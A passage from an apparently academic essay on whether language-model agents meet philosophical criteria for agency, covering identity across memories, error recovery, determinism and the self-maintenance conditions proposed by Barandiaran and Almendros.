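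A stable identity matters because attributing a plan to an agent assumes that the same agent will persist to carry it out. Perrier and Bennett recognise that harnesses add memory, tools and planning, but say these reduce the problem and do not solve it. Stored memories are just more text for the model to read, and somebody has to choose which ones to include. If two agents share a model but use different memories, or one agent switches between memories, it is unclear how many agents there are.

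They also reply to the objection that people and companies change too. A person continues to exist however anyone describes them, and a company's identity depends on stable legal practices. A language-model agent has neither kind of stability, since changing the description it reads can change its apparent goals.

Better recovery could answer part of this argument. Perrier and Bennett write that one contradictory token can unravel a whole plan, but the reasoning models that von Recum and colleagues tested usually reached the right answer despite an inserted false statement. An agent that pursued the same goal despite rewordings, tool failures and changes of harness would show much of the consistency Perrier and Bennett ask for. They recommend measuring stability, and accept that how far these features undermine agency is largely an empirical question.

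The randomness of a model's output depends partly on its settings. Woo and colleagues ran models in a mode that always produces the same output from the same input, and all 630 of the synthetic conversations they repeated were identical token for token. Those models still responded differently when an error appeared elsewhere in the conversation, so sensitivity to presentation is a more serious problem for control than randomness.

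Recovery tests cannot establish how many agents there are when several share a model, or whether a copy with the same memory is the same agent. But guidance of a single task may not depend on the answers. The goal and the record of earlier steps stay in the context from one request to the next, which gives the combined system some continuity while the task lasts. This continuity can be fragile, as when Codex's compaction replaces the record with a shorter one.

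### Systems that do not maintain themselves

Barandiaran and Almendros set a more demanding standard. They accept that language models could count as agents on theories that treat thinking as information processing. Their own approach starts from living things, and asks whether a system does something by itself according to its own goals or norms. They require three things:

- **Individuality:** the system produces or sustains itself, and so separates itself from its surroundings.
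- **Normativity:** its own continued existence makes some outcomes good or bad for it.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** it is the source of its dealings with its surroundings, and regulates them according to those norms.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar has all three. Its metabolism builds the bacterium, including the membrane that separates it from the water. Sugar is good for it because it needs sugar to stay alive, and it changes its movement to get more. A person's habits can ground agency in a similar way at another level, because habits persist through use and together form an identity that the person acts to preserve.

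Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that a language model lacks individuality, because people build and maintain it, and normativity, because people chose the target it is trained toward. They accept that it partly meets the remaining condition, because its output becomes its next input, and a harness can strengthen this effect. Their conclusion is about autonomous agency, and they leave open whether such systems can operate as if they were agents.

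One of their supporting observations is that models fail to recognise their own mistakes without prompting, which they say reveals a lack of norms. This observation is weaker than it was, because reasoning models now often stop and correct themselves without being asked. Better recovery would also strengthen the case that a model is a source of its interactions, particularly if it looked for faults that no message had reported.

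But an agent can notice an error without having anything at stake in it. If the sales agent corrects a false total, it is applying the standard set by the manager's request, and its own existence doesn't depend on the result. Even a perfect recovery rate would not show that the agent produces itself or has needs of its own. A system that obtained and maintained the computers it ran on would come nearer to meeting these conditions, but for reasons that have little to do with how well it handles a refused request.

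This objection extends to guidance only if guidance requires a self-maintaining agent. Frankfurt's spider is alive, but his account of guidance appeals to its control over its legs, not to its metabolism. Chai and Railton treat agency as a set of capacities that come in degrees, including representing the environment, pursuing goals, planning and learning from feedback. They find little reason to deny a modest form of agency to a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and switches itself on when the floor is dusty. They also discuss today's AI agents as having agency, though they note that people still set most of these systems' goals. On their view, a system that recovered better from errors would have more of some of these capacities, even if it never had a goal of its own.
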